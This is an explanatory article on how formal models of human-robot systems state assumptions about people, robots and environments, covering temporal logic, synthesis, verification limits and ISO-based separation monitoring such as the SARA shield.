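# Explicit assumptions in formal models of human-robot systems

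## What a formal guarantee about a robot and a person says

Formal methods are mathematical techniques for proving that a system does what its designers require. Engineers use them on aircraft controls, for instance to show that an aircraft can never be in take-off mode and landing mode at once. More recently, some researchers have applied them to human-robot interaction, the study of robots that work with or near people. A proof in this field shows that if the person, the robot and the surroundings meet certain conditions (the assumptions), then the robot's behaviour has a certain property (the guarantee).

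Researchers developed the case for stating such assumptions, about people as well as machines, at the seminar *Verification and Synthesis of Human-Robot Interaction* (2019), held from 17 to 22 February 2019 at Schloss Dagstuhl, a computer-science meeting centre in Germany. The seminar brought together thirty-six people from robotics, formal methods and psychology. Fifteen of them, led by Hadas Kress-Gazit of Cornell University, later wrote an article for *Communications of the ACM*, *Formalizing and Guaranteeing Human-Robot Interaction* (Kress-Gazit, Eder and colleagues, 2021). They argue that nobody can realistically verify a complete human-robot system, so a formal model must state its assumptions about the human, the robot and the environment. Stating them, they write, shows the limits of the guarantee and helps designers build systems that degrade gracefully, which means losing only part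 of the guarantee when an assumption fails.

### An arm, a worker and a cell

Suppose a robot arm fetches parts for a worker at a bench. They share a cell, the industrial term for the work area around a robot. The arm rests at a hand-over point above the bench. When the worker wants a part, she presses two buttons at the edge of the bench, one with each hand, so both hands are clear of the arm's path at that moment. The arm starts at once, picks a part from a tray, returns, and holds the part out without moving until she takes it.

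A designer who wants to prove something about this cell might assume three things:

- The worker never reaches into the arm's path while the arm is under way.
- The arm's gripper never loses a part that it has closed on.
- The tray in the cell always has a part in it, within the arm's reach.

A real proof would need many more assumptions (the power stays on, the buttons work, no second person walks in). Some published papers list such assumptions. *Specifying and Synthesizing Human-Robot Handovers*, by Kshirsagar, Kress-Gazit and Hoffman, has a paragraph labeled "Assumptions". It assumes, for example, that the human hand always stays where the robot can reach it and that the workspace contains only one object.

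The proof is about a formal model, a mathematical description of the system exact enough to prove things from. In the simplest kind, time runs in steps, and the model records which of a few basic statements are true at each step. Seven are enough for the cell: *request* (the worker presses the buttons), *underway* (the arm has left the hand-over point and is not yet back with a part), *reach* (her hand is just crossing into the arm's path), *hand* (her hand is in the path), *dropped* (the gripper has lost a part), *stocked* (the tray has a part in it) and *offered* (the arm stands still with a part held out). The model omits everything else, including the worker's tiredness and the weight of the part.

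A specification states precisely what the system must and must not do. *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (Lamport, 1977) divided such requirements into two kinds that call for different methods of proof. A safety property requires that something bad never happens. In the cell, one safety property is that the worker's hand is never in the arm's path while the arm is moving. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, such as that every request leads to a part.

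Designers need both safety and liveness properties because doing nothing is usually safe. An arm that never moves satisfies the safety property but is useless. Kress-Gazit and colleagues make the same point about a self-driving car joining a motorway. The safest course is to wait until no other vehicle is near, which on a busy road may take all day. A camera could record the moment a safety property is violated, but no recording can show that a liveness property has been violated, because the arm may still deliver the part later.

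### "Always" and "eventually"

Many designers write specifications in linear temporal logic (LTL), a language for properties over time. An LTL formula is true or false of a whole run, that is, of an unending sequence of steps. It uses the ordinary connectives ¬ ("not"), ∧ ("and") and → ("if ... then"), and adds operators for time. Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs (2026), in *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control*, single out two as especially useful. G, read "always", means that what follows holds at this step and every later one. F, read "eventually", means that what follows holds now or at some later step. The two requirements on the cell then become:

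G (*underway* → ¬*hand*)

G (*request* → F *offered*)

To check the liveness formula, suppose the worker presses the buttons at step 0, the arm is under way from step 1 to step 8, and it holds out a part at step 9. At every step without a request, the condition inside the brackets is met because its "if" part is false. At step 0 the "if" part is true, so *offered* must be true at that step or a later one, and it is true at step 9. If she presses the buttons again at step 12, the formula requires *offered* to be true again at step 12 or later. The operators can also be nested directly, as in G F *request*, which means that at every step another request still lies ahead, so the worker keeps asking for parts forever.

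"Eventually" sets no deadline, so a part that arrives next year satisfies the formula. Designers who need deadlines use signal temporal logic, a relative of LTL that puts time bounds on the operators. Kshirsagar and colleagues specified their handover this way, and in one simulation they varied how long the robot had to reach the handover location. The robot arrived in time when it was allowed two or three seconds, but with one second the software could find no motion that met the requirement, and the robot stopped.

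The assumptions are written in the same language: G (*underway* → ¬*reach*) for the worker, G ¬*dropped* for the arm and G *stocked* for the cell. The assumption about the worker closely resembles the safety requirement, but it covers less. If her hand is already in the path before the arm sets off, the controller must keep the arm still. The controller cannot deal with a hand that enters while the arm is moving, because the arm needs time to stop, so the designer assumes that the worker will not reach in then.

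### What follows when an assumption fails

Let Ass be the three assumptions joined by "and", and let Gua be the two requirements. *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues, 2014) gives the standard form of the claim to be proved as Ass → Gua. Like any "if ... then" in logic, the claim is false in only one of four cases, when Ass is true and Gua is false.

| Assumptions | Guarantee | Ass → Gua | In the cell |
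|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | The worker keeps clear and gets her parts. |
| true | false | **false** | The worker keeps clear, the gripper and tray are in order, and no part ever comes. |
| false | true | true | The tray runs empty, a colleague refills it, and the part comes late. |
| false | false | true | The worker reaches in while the arm is under way, and the arm sweeps on. |

A proof of Ass → Gua rules out only the case marked false, in which the assumptions hold and the guarantee fails. If an assumption is broken, the implication is true whatever the robot does. Each of the three assumptions begins with "always", so a single breach makes that assumption false for the entire run. For example, if the tray stands empty for a minute on Monday, a controller that drives the arm into the worker's hand on Tuesday still satisfies the formula.

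This matters when software writes the controller, because the software may produce any controller that the formula allows. Bloem and colleagues imagine a flight control system built on the assumption that fewer than 100 planes arrive at the same time. If 100 arrive at once, the system may stop serving planes altogether and still satisfy its specification.

Worse, a controller may be able to cause the breach itself. In another of their examples, adapted here to the cell, the designer assumes that the worker will keep asking for parts forever and will never repeat a request before the arm has answered it. If the arm never moves, then after her first request the worker must either ask again too soon or stop asking. Either way she breaks an assumption, so the motionless arm meets its specification. *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis* (2008) therefore requires, among other conditions, that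 the system not be able to falsify an assumption trivially. Bloem and colleagues regard the plain implication as necessary but far from sufficient, and researchers have proposed several repairs.

### Four ways to gain confidence in a system

Kress-Gazit and colleagues order four techniques by how exhaustively each covers a system's possible behaviours. More exhaustive techniques take more computation and require cruder models.

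Synthesis, at the exhaustive end, automatically constructs a controller from the specification. Reactive synthesis treats the task as a game between the robot and an environment that may do anything the assumptions allow, and looks for a strategy with which the robot always wins. *Toward Achieving Formal Guarantees for Human-Aware Controllers in Human-Robot Interactions* (Schlossman, Kim and colleagues, 2019) applies this to a mobile robot that brings work to a person and carries the finished pieces away. The assumptions, written as formulas, are that the person will not step into a position the robot is visibly heading for, and that anyone in the way will have moved by the next time step, since the robot asks them to. The guarantee is that the person's backlog of work will never reach zero or exceed 87% of the maximum, and that the robot will keep returning to the drop-off counter. The software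 found a controller in under five seconds.

The proof required a very simple model of the person. Schlossman and colleagues give the worker three states (working, waiting, and receiving new work) and a backlog that shrinks at a steady rate, which they call a toy model. The modeled worker also never leaves her post. In a thirty-minute trial with the real robot, the worker left for three minutes and the robot waited for her, but it was following a rule that the researchers had added by hand for the experiment and that the proof did not cover.

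Formal verification at design time starts from an existing controller. Model checking, its most automatic form, explores every possible behaviour of the model, while theorem proving reasons from axioms. The result is either a proof that the specification holds or a counterexample, which is a run in which it fails.

Runtime monitoring checks the system's actual behaviour as it happens, rather than all possible behaviours. In the cell, a monitor connected to a camera could watch for *reach* during *underway* and trigger a stop. It could not detect a violation of "every request eventually leads to a part" unless the designer added a deadline. Monitoring does not change the design, so Kress-Gazit and colleagues consider it, in a sense, the lightest way to bring formal methods into a project.

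Testing, in simulation or with real people, copes with the most complex and realistic systems, and proves nothing about the runs that nobody tried.

Exhaustive and realistic methods can give very different results for a handover much like the one in the running example. In *A Corroborative Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams*, Webster, Western and colleagues (2016) studied a humanoid robot that holds out an object and lets go once its sensors indicate that the person is looking at the object, has a hand on it and is pulling. Model checking gave a probability of 99.9995% for a successful handover. In simulation, 80 out of 100 handovers succeeded. In trials with ten volunteers making ten attempts each, 88 out of 100 succeeded.

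Most of the gap between model and simulation came from the gripper. Simulated objects sometimes slipped out of the robot's hand, and the formal model had no such event in it. Webster and colleagues had in effect made the running example's assumption about the gripper without writing it down. (The simulation erred the other way. It had the grip failing in 20% of attempts, and the real robot dropped 3 objects in 100.)

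They then corrected the model piece by piece. Using the sensor failure rates from the trials changed almost nothing, because the modelled robot could reread a faulty sensor until it got the right answer. Limiting the robot to one reading per handover lowered the figure to 90.0%. Adding a 2% rate of grip failure lowered it to 88.2%, and adding a rare crash of the motion-planning software lowered it to 88.0%. This matches the volunteers' 88%, but most of the corrected rates came from those same 100 handovers, which makes the match weaker evidence. Also, eight of the ten volunteers were roboticists, and all ten had practised until they succeeded three times in a row.

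Each technique also left gaps that another covered. One requirement was that the robot's hand move slower than 250 millimetres per second when within 10 centimetres of the person. Webster and colleagues could not state this requirement in the formal model, which contained no speeds or distances, and in 500 simulated handovers the robot and person never came that close. Only the physical trials tested it, and the robot complied in all 90 that yielded a verdict. The software crash occurred once in the 500 simulations but never in the trials with volunteers.

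Another requirement was that the robot must not let go if the person is not ready. The trials gave no evidence on this, because every volunteer was ready every time. The model checker returned a probability of 1 that the requirement held. But Webster and colleagues had set the modelled person, too, to look, reach and pull correctly every time, so the requirement seems to have held in large part because that person was hardly ever unready.

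## Why a complete human-robot system cannot be verified

Webster and colleagues' study modelled a person who, unlike real people, never made a mistake. Kress-Gazit and colleagues consider it unrealistic to model everything that matters about the person, the robot and the room, because physical systems are uncertain, people differ, and people and robots affect one another. Other researchers add that the computation is too large, that no algorithm can do parts of it, and that nobody can write down everything the robot ought to do.

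Some of these obstacles would remain even if computers were infinitely fast. Others depend on how much effort a proof takes, which fell steeply in 2026.

### A proof stops at the model

On 5 October 1960, radar at the American early-warning station at Thule in Greenland picked up the rising moon, and the station signalled a large Soviet missile attack. The people who met to assess the threat did not believe the warning, partly because Khrushchev was in New York, and nobody fired back. Smith (1985) argued in *The Limits of Correctness* that a proof that the station's software was correct could not have prevented the alarm.

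Smith's reason applies to every program. A programmer models the part of the world that the program will deal with, and writes the program in terms of that model. A proof of correctness shows that the program agrees with the model. It does not establish that the model fits the world, and Smith held that no theory of that fit existed. For instance, some traffic lights detect waiting vehicles by their metal. A proof could show that such a light serves every vehicle it detects, but cyclists would still wait at red because a bicycle contains too little metal to register.

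In *Program Verification*, Fetzer (1988) argued that program verification is "not even a theoretical possibility" as a completely reliable method. He reasoned that deduction can establish facts about an algorithm, because an algorithm is a logical structure, but cannot guarantee what a program will do on a machine, because a running program is a physical process.

In the letter *Editorial Process Verification*, Ardis, Basili and eight other verification researchers (1989) called Fetzer's article ill-informed, irresponsible and dangerous. They wrote that he was attacking a straw man, because he had cited no published claim of an absolute guarantee and many technical papers carefully stated the limits of proof. In a reply printed below the letter, Fetzer said that Hoare and Dijkstra, two pioneers of the field, had in substance made such claims. He added that absolute verification is conclusive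 but does not apply to physical systems, which allow only relative, inconclusive verification.

In *Fetzer*, a message to a mailing list on system safety, Ladkin (2019) refutes in a few lines the claim that it is impossible to verify a real program. Verification compares a program with a specification, and if the specification is one that everything satisfies, the proof takes a single step. The argument also shows how little a successful proof may be worth, since such a specification excludes no accident.

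Despite the insults, the two sides agreed on more than they admitted. Neither thought a proof could establish how a physical machine will behave without premises about the machine. *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (Bhargavan, 2026) describes the practice that follows from this. Bhargavan and his colleagues tell users of their verified software what they checked, against which specification, on what trusted assumptions and with what limitations.

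The proof for the cell with the arm and the worker assumes G ¬*dropped*, meaning that the gripper never drops a part, and only trials with real grippers can show how nearly true this is. A designer could instead use the drop rate that Webster and colleagues measured, but that is also an assumption, because the rate was measured with particular objects and a particular gripper. Fisher (2023), in a set of workshop slides titled *Our assumptions will very likely be wrong; the unexpected will probably occur*, gives the example of a robot that will succeed in digging a hole 73% of the time. That number depends on how the model treats the physics of sand, what counts as digging and as success, and whether future attempts will resemble past ones.

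### People who differ, and who change

Robots of the same type are nearly identical, so one model can represent them all. Kress-Gazit and colleagues point out that no comparable model of a typical human exists. Even choosing the quantities in which people vary seems impossible to them.

The lack of a typical person does not by itself rule out a proof, because the proof can rely on assumptions that hold for everyone, such as that nobody's hand moves faster than some generous limit. But such assumptions exclude very little, so the robot has to be very cautious. For some purposes, one simple model may be enough. Kress-Gazit and colleagues mention driver-assistance systems that watch where a driver is looking and suggest a break when the eyes stop moving, whoever the driver is.

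Mutual influence is harder to deal with. People tend to grow less careful with a machine as they get used to it, cutting corners and leaving less room around obstacles. The worker in the cell might keep her hands back for a month and then start reaching in early because the arm has never hurt her. The proof about the controller relies on an assumption about her behaviour, which the controller itself influences. If the designer slows the arm down to be safe, she may lose patience and break the assumption sooner.

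A formal model can include a person whose behavior depends on the robot's. Reactive synthesis already treats the person as a player who responds to the robot's moves, so a model could contain a worker who takes more risks after every safe delivery. But the designer does not know how real workers would respond to a robot that has not been built. Trials can show this only once the robot exists, and each redesign makes the earlier trials less relevant.

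The changes also happen at different speeds. A worker tires within a day, while a patient may gain or lose ability over months. One change can also lead to another. Kress-Gazit and colleagues suggest that driving conventions may differ around the world because drivers repeatedly encounter and adapt to one another.

### Counting the states

More detailed models take more computation to check. The simple model of the cell has seven basic true-or-false statements, so it has at most 2⁷ = 128 states. Like Webster and colleagues' formal model, it contains no distances or speeds. A designer could add them coarsely, with ten steps in each direction and ten levels of speed.

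| Added to the model | Multiplies the count by | States, at most |
|---|---|---|
| Seven basic statements | – | 128 |
| Positions of the gripper and one hand | 1,000,000 | 128 million |
| Speeds of both | 100 | 12.8 billion |
| Position and speed of the other hand | 10,000 | 1.3 × 10¹⁴ |
| Whether each of the last ten deliveries went smoothly | 1,024 | 1.3 × 10¹⁷ |
| A second worker in the same detail | about 10¹¹ | 1.3 × 10²⁸ |

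A computer that checked a billion states a second would need about four years for the model with one worker, and more than 400 billion years for the model with two. These times are upper limits, because many of the combinations cannot occur (the hand's position already determines whether it is in the path) and good model checkers handle large groups of states together. Still, each new detail multiplies the number of states.

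This obstacle is purely one of cost. A finite model always has an answer, and an exhaustive search would find it in the end.

### Sets that no algorithm can compute exactly

Rounding positions to ten steps was a simplification, because arms and hands move continuously. A hybrid automaton describes them more faithfully. It has modes, such as "moving" and "braking", and in each mode equations govern how quantities like position and speed change. To prove that the arm and hand never collide, a tool has to find the reachable set, which here means every state the two could get into at any time after they start.

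*Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2018) describes how the tool takes the possible starting values in one mode and works out the region they can reach before the mode changes. The values at the moment of change become the starting values for the next mode, and so on. Since the arm may re-enter a mode with different values each time, the tool may have to analyse the same mode repeatedly.

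No algorithm is guaranteed to finish this task with an exact answer for every hybrid automaton. Dennis and colleagues note that the problem is decidable (some algorithm always answers it correctly) only for limited classes of hybrid automata. In linear hybrid automata, the class that tools use most often, a quantity's rate of change cannot depend on the quantity itself. This excludes an arm whose brakes slow it in proportion to its speed.

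Of all the obstacles, this one most clearly deserves to be called "impossible", but it probably matters least, because a designer can compute a larger set that is certain to contain the exact one. If the larger set contains no collision, neither does the exact set. However, this method will reject some safe designs.

### Requirements that nobody can finish writing

Even a perfect model would need a specification. Kress-Gazit and colleagues describe a rehabilitation robot that helps a patient move. It must keep the patient upright without helping more than necessary, because the patient benefits from doing the work.

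A designer can define "upright" in terms of physical positions. Over-assistance is harder to define because it depends on what the patient could have managed without help, which changes during therapy. The designer might use a substitute, such as a cap on the share of the effort that the robot supplies, and prove that the robot stays within it. A physiotherapist would still have to judge whether the cap is a good measure of over-assistance, because that can't be formally proved.

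Social norms raise the same difficulty. An information robot in an airport should not interrupt people, and should tell them only what is true and relevant. Some of its failures are also worse than others. Standing too close to someone is a minor failure, but dropping an object that a person was helping to carry may affect how that person treats the robot for a long time. Kress-Gazit and colleagues want formal ways to rank such failures, so that a robot can fail in the less harmful way.

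Smith located the problem in the word "correct". In his example, the people want peace, which the president takes to mean a strong defence, and the defence department takes that to mean nuclear weapons. The request then passes through designers, companies and engineers to a technician, who writes a program to tell a two-volt signal from a four-volt one. A proof can show that the program meets the technician's instructions, but nobody can prove that those instructions contain everything the people wanted.

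Designers can still specify some of their requirements and prove that the system meets those requirements, but they cannot prove that the specification is complete.

### What cheaper proof changes

For decades these distinctions made little practical difference, because few projects had the resources for a proof of any kind. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the firm Theorem in which Claude, Anthropic's language model, proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Such work used to take experts years. Claude also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, puts the output at a billion lines of Rocq, a language for machine-checked proofs.

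If roboticists adopt the same methods, the size of a formal model should become a much smaller obstacle. A deductive proof does not have to check states one at a time, and a language model can write proofs far longer than any engineer would attempt.

The limits of the proofs for 123 libraries show what would remain unverified. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover the entry points of 239 test programs, inputs under 64 megabytes, and a modelled computer with a RISC-V processor and the Linux operating system. They prove that the programs exit normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check.

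The model of the processor is trustworthy because manufacturers build chips to match RISC-V, a published standard. Workers are not made to a specification, so a model of the worker has to come from observing them.

Keles warns that even for software, somebody has to trust the definitions, the models of the machine and of Linux, and the program that checks the proofs. He also thinks that correctness gets harder to define as software comes closer to its users. He compares software to a car, where the engine is well engineered and has a simple interface, while the seat has to satisfy guidelines, customers' demands and taste. In a robot that hands parts to a person, the motor control is like the engine, and the robot's behavior toward the person is like the seat.

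Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, write that as proofs become easier to produce, the bottleneck moves to specification, modelling and the choice of assumptions. They work for a verification company and so have an interest in saying this, but it follows from the form of the claim a designer proves, Ass → Gua. Making this implication easier to prove does not make Ass true.

Faster verification could help indirectly with the human part of the system. A designer who can get a proof overnight can try a dozen assumptions about the worker and see which guarantees hold under each.

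### Letting the person do anything

The proofs about libraries limit the size of an input but assume nothing about its contents. One could object that there is likewise no need to model people, because a proof could allow the worker to do anything she is able to do and show that the robot can handle it.

A program can cope with any input because it can reject a malformed file, but a robot arm cannot keep a hand out of its path. Suppose the worker may do anything, and she presses the buttons to request a part. To bring her the part, the arm must leave the hand-over point, and once it has left, she can put her hand in its path, which breaks the safety property G (*underway* → ¬*hand*). The controller can prevent this only by never setting off, which breaks the liveness property G (*request* → F *offered*). So no controller satisfies both properties.

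Even a robot that can always get out of a person's way may never manage to charge. *Adapting to the Behavior of Environments with Bounded Memory* (Raju, Ehlers and Topcu, 2021) describes a person and a robot sharing a workspace with three charging stations, each in its own lane. They take turns moving to a neighbouring location. The robot must avoid the person, and when it needs power it must stay at a station for two consecutive time steps. Whenever the robot enters a lane, the person may enter it too, forcing the robot to back off before it has charged.

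If a specification does not exclude a person who shadows the robot forever, a synthesis tool may correctly report that no controller exists. Yet Raju and colleagues remark that an engineer would write one by hand. It would work whenever the person at least occasionally stayed clear, for instance because she had something else to do. Assuming nothing about people is compatible with many safety properties, but it can rule out the work the robot was bought to do.

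Raju and colleagues require no knowledge of the person's goals and assume only that a machine with a limited number of memory states could produce her behaviour. She needs one state for each lane she blocks and one more to return to her starting place. With three states she can block at most two lanes, so the robot can move about safely, watch how she responds, and find the station she leaves free. With four states she can block all three lanes and keep the robot from ever charging. The robot's controller acts as if the person were one particular machine until she does something that machine would not do, then tries the next.

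The best known method for solving the general version of this problem takes time that is doubly exponential in the number of memory states. In the simplest such formula, 2 to the power 2ᵏ for k states, three states give 256, four give 65,536 and five give more than 4 billion. Raju and colleagues prove that the problem is at least as hard as any in the class PSPACE, and nobody knows a fast general method for the hardest problems in that class. The problem becomes easier, though still hard in the worst case, if the robot can always test the person's reactions without getting stuck.

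Limiting a person's memory in the model also creates a problem that more computing power cannot solve. A small child could follow a robot into whichever lane it picks, but doing so takes four states of memory. A limit of three states is therefore a strong assumption about a person, and memory states are hard to measure in people.

### Checking only the robot's decisions

Dennis and colleagues hold that it is impossible to exhaustively verify an autonomous system together with its environment. A coarse model of the environment may differ greatly from the real one, and a detailed model may be too hard to analyse. Either way, the assumptions are deep inside the model, where users and even the modellers may overlook them. So they verify only the part of the robot's program that makes decisions.

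That part, called a rational agent, keeps explicit records of its beliefs, its goals and its intentions (what it has decided to do). The aim is to prove that the agent never deliberately chooses an option that it believes to be unsafe. The requirement changes from G ¬*bad*, "nothing bad ever happens", to G B ¬*bad*, where B stands for "the agent believes that". The proof tool runs the actual decision-making program on every combination of sensor reports, so the result does not depend on how the world behaves.

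One example from Dennis and colleagues is a robot that searches a collapsed building, which they model as a three-by-three grid. The robot detects a person only when both are in the same square. It visits squares that it has not yet checked, and it may leave once it believes either that it has found the person or that the area is empty. Dennis and colleagues proved two properties of the robot's reasoning. If it believes it can leave, then it believes either that it has found the person or that the area is empty. If it never believes that it sees a person, then it will eventually believe that it has been to every square.

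Neither result shows that the robot will find anybody. Dennis and colleagues proved that the robot eventually finds the person, but only after adding three assumptions: the sensors are accurate, the robot is in the square where it believes it is, and the person stays in one square throughout. The proof fails without the last assumption. If a survivor crawls from an unchecked square into a checked one, a robot that never goes back will miss them, conclude that the area is empty, and leave. Both results about the robot's reasoning would still be true in that case.

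The same is true when robots work together. A companion robot, the lifter, lifts rubble off the person once the searcher has sent it a message. Proving that the lifter will eventually believe the person is free requires assuming that messages arrive. In a version where the lifter keeps working until its sensors report that the rubble is clear, even that belief cannot be proved, because the sensors may never report this. Dennis and colleagues could prove only that the lifter will either believe the person is free or form the intention to free her.

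Smith had already objected to this kind of retreat. He wrote that designers who specify a system relative to its operators' actions end up describing its internal workings instead of its effects, and he compared the result to a fine cog in a misshapen wheel. His objection holds in the cell, where a proof that the arm never sets off while it believes a hand is in its path will not protect a worker whom the camera cannot see. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (Quartey, 2026) finds the same gap in robots built on today's large learned models, whose greater abilities do not establish that a robot's internal picture of the world still matches reality.

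But the method separates two questions that a single large model would mix together. The first is whether the robot decides sensibly on the information it has, which matters when a regulator wants to know if it would decide as a human operator would. A proof can answer that question outright. The second is whether the information and the person are as the designer supposed. The assumption that the survivor stays still appears as a separate line in the argument, so a rescue worker with no training in logic could read it and object. Fisher, one of the researchers behind the search-robot proof, expects such assumptions to be wrong quite often. He advises designers to write them down anyway, check them while the robot is running, and give the robot a way to recover when one fails.

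## The first view: assume only physical limits on the person

If the worker in a robot cell may do anything at all, no controller can both fetch parts for her and keep a moving arm clear of her. The weakest assumption a designer can add is a limit on how fast she moves. Matthias Althoff, Jakob Thumm and their colleagues at the Technical University of Munich prove robots safe under this assumption, and the safety standards for industrial machinery use nearly the same one.

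One reason to assume only physical limits is that a robot can know little about a person. A camera can show where a worker's hand is but not what she means to do with it, and any model of her intentions will sometimes be wrong. Thumm and Althoff (2022) argue in *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments* that even a very low chance of collision is often unacceptable near people. Assuming a limit on how fast a person can move requires no guess about intentions, and the limit applies equally to an experienced worker and to a visitor who has never seen the robot. It is also more likely than most assumptions to hold when workers grow careless around a familiar machine, because carelessness alone does not make a hand much faster.

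A speed limit does not keep the worker's hand out of the arm's path, so the designer has to relax the safety requirement as well. The designer replaces G (*underway* → ¬*hand*) with a requirement that the arm stop before anybody can touch it. The worker may then reach in whenever she likes. If she leaves her hand there, the arm stays stopped and no part arrives, so the guarantee covers safety but not liveness.

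### The protective distance

Engineers call this approach speed and separation monitoring. Sensors track the distance between the robot and the nearest person, and the robot slows down or stops before that distance falls below a protective distance S. Kim, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing*, calculate it with a formula that follows ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for robots that work alongside people:

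S = (t_r + t_s) v_h + t_r v_r + b + C + z_r + z_s

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| v_h | Speed of the person toward the robot | 1.6 m/s |
| t_r | Reaction time, until the robot starts to brake | 0.1 s |
| t_s | Stopping time, from the start of braking to standstill | 0.4 s |
| v_r | Speed of the robot toward the person | 1.0 m/s |
| b | Distance the robot covers while braking | 0.2 m |
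| C | Allowance for how far a body part can intrude before the sensors register it | 0.2 m, including z_r and z_s |
| z_r, z_s | Uncertainty about the positions of the robot and the person | (in the 0.2 m above) |

In the example, the person walks for half a second and covers 0.8 m. The arm travels 0.1 m before it starts to brake and 0.2 m while braking. With the margin of 0.2 m, the protective distance is 1.3 m.

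Now suppose the person runs at 3.0 m/s. She covers 1.5 m in the same half second, so the required distance is 2.0 m, and a robot that starts to react at 1.3 m is 0.7 m short. The shortfall is the excess speed multiplied by the total response time, (3.0 − 1.6) × 0.5, so it grows by half a metre for each extra metre per second.

The physical consequences also grow gradually, although the proof fails as soon as the person exceeds 1.6 m/s. If the sensors are exact, the margin alone is enough to prevent contact with a person moving at 2.0 m/s. The runner would hit the arm about a third of a second after the robot detected her, by which time the arm would have slowed from 1.0 to about 0.4 m/s.

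A robot that stops faster is less affected by this kind of violation. Kim and colleagues give their arm a reaction time of 0.1 s and a stopping time of 0.01 s. Even though they assume a faster person (2 m/s), their protective distance is about half a metre, and each extra metre per second of the person's speed adds only 11 cm.

The robot doesn't have to choose between full speed and a stop. Faroni, Beschi and Pedrocchi (2022), in *Safety-aware time-optimal motion planning with uncertain human state estimation*, rearrange the formula to give the highest speed that the robot may have at a given distance. If a is the robot's deceleration and C now stands for the whole margin, the limit is:

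v_max = √(v_h² + (a t_r)² + 2a(S − C)) − a t_r − v_h

The arm in the example decelerates at 2.5 m/s². It may approach the person at up to 1.0 m/s when she is 1.3 m away, 0.52 m/s at 0.8 m and 0.18 m/s at 0.5 m. At 0.36 m it may not approach at all.

### Where the speed limit comes from

The figure of 1.6 m/s comes from ISO 13855, an International Organization for Standardization (ISO) standard that specifies how far from a hazard to place safeguards such as light curtains and two-hand buttons. *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, a guide from the safety equipment maker Pilz, gives the 2024 edition's speeds as 1.6 m/s for walking and 2.0 m/s for arms and hands. Designers may use the lower speed for arms and hands if the resulting distance is at least half a metre. The 2024 edition also added a formula for moving hazards. For the example, this formula gives the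 same 1.3 m, plus a small allowance if the machine could still be speeding up while its safety system reacts.

Neither speed is really a physical limit. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024) describes them as "time tested and proven in practical experience" and excludes running, jumping and falling, as did the previous edition (ISO, 2010). The current standard also covers only people aged 14 and over. In practice, then, this view makes an empirical assumption about behaviour, that people near the robot walk. A designer who doubts this can assume a running speed instead, which takes 0.7 m more floor space in the example.

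The Munich group has used both figures. Thumm and Althoff assumed that no human joint moves faster than 2 m/s. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2024) assumed 1.6 m/s for every body part and cited the same edition of the standard. The robot in that paper works within arm's reach of people, where the standard's speed for hands is 2.0 m/s, so the higher figure looks like the safer choice.

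Manufacturers have a legal reason to follow the standard. Once the European Union has cited it in its Official Journal, a machine that complies with it is presumed to meet the corresponding requirements of EU machinery law.

The main standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218. According to IBF Solutions, a machine-safety firm, the standard's 2025 revision incorporated the content of ISO/TS 15066 and lists three types of collaboration: speed and separation monitoring; hand-guided control, in which a person leads the robot by hand; and power and force limiting, which allows the robot to touch people if the contact is gentle enough. ISO's *Robotics* (2025), the part of the standard on robot applications and cells, does not apply to medical uses, healthcare or places where the public has access, so the rehabilitation robot and the airport robot discussed earlier fall outside it.

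### How SARA shield works

The formula treats the person and the robot as two points on a line. SARA shield, the Munich group's software, makes a similar calculation for every part of the body and every link of the arm. (The name stands for "Safe Autonomous human-robot collaboration through Reachability Analysis".) Some other program, the controller, proposes where the arm should go. The shield then repeats the following steps, 250 times a second in the 2022 version:

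1. It plans an intended trajectory toward the proposed goal and takes the next time step of it.
2. It appends a failsafe trajectory, which brakes the arm along the same path to a complete stop.
3. It computes reachable sets for the whole period until the arm would be at rest. For the person, it starts from the measured position of each body part, allows for measurement error and delay, and expands the region in every direction at the speed limit. For the arm, it encloses the planned movement of each link.
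4. It represents each region as a capsule, which is a cylinder with a half-sphere at each end, and checks whether any capsule of the arm intersects any capsule of the person.
5. If none do, the arm carries out the one intended step. If any do, the arm follows the failsafe trajectory from the last check that succeeded.

If the robot arm needs 0.4 s to stop, the capsule around a person's hand grows by 64 cm in every direction during that time. The true reachable set is smaller, because an elbow does not bend backwards, so the capsule is a safe overestimate of the kind described earlier. Capsules also make the check fast, because two capsules intersect exactly when the distance between their centre lines is at most the sum of their radii. A check took about half a millisecond on a laptop.

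The safety proof is by induction. The arm starts at rest, which is safe. Suppose that at some step the arm has a failsafe trajectory that passed the check. If the new trajectory also passes, the arm moves one step and again has a checked way to stop. If the new trajectory fails, the arm uses the old one, which is still valid because the check covered every place the person could reach before the arm came to rest. So the arm always has a safe way to stop. The proof holds only if a stopped robot is safe, which is true of an arm bolted to a bench but not of every robot.

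### Why the controller needs no proof

The induction does not depend on where the proposed goal came from. The controller could be a neural network, a random number generator or a buggy program. As long as the assumptions hold, even a controller that makes the arm useless cannot make it hit someone while the arm is moving. Engineers can also retrain the controller without redoing the proof.

Thumm and Althoff tested this in simulation with a controller that learned by reinforcement learning, or trial and error with rewards. The simulated arm had six joints and stood on a table. A person animated from a motion-capture recording walked up to the table and used a wrench. The controller chose a new intermediate goal five times a second and trained for 6,000 episodes.

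When the goals were random, the controller caused a dangerous collision in about 20% of episodes without the shield and in none with it. Both versions reached the goal in about 65% of episodes. With the shield, another 10% of episodes ended when the person walked into the stationary arm, which the guarantee permits, and 25% ran out of time, mostly because the person was blocking the way.

In a second experiment, the person stood on the shortest path to the goal. The unshielded controller collided in almost every episode during the first half of training and in about a quarter of episodes later, and it never learned to get around the person. The shielded controller did learn to, probably because collisions did not cut its training episodes short.

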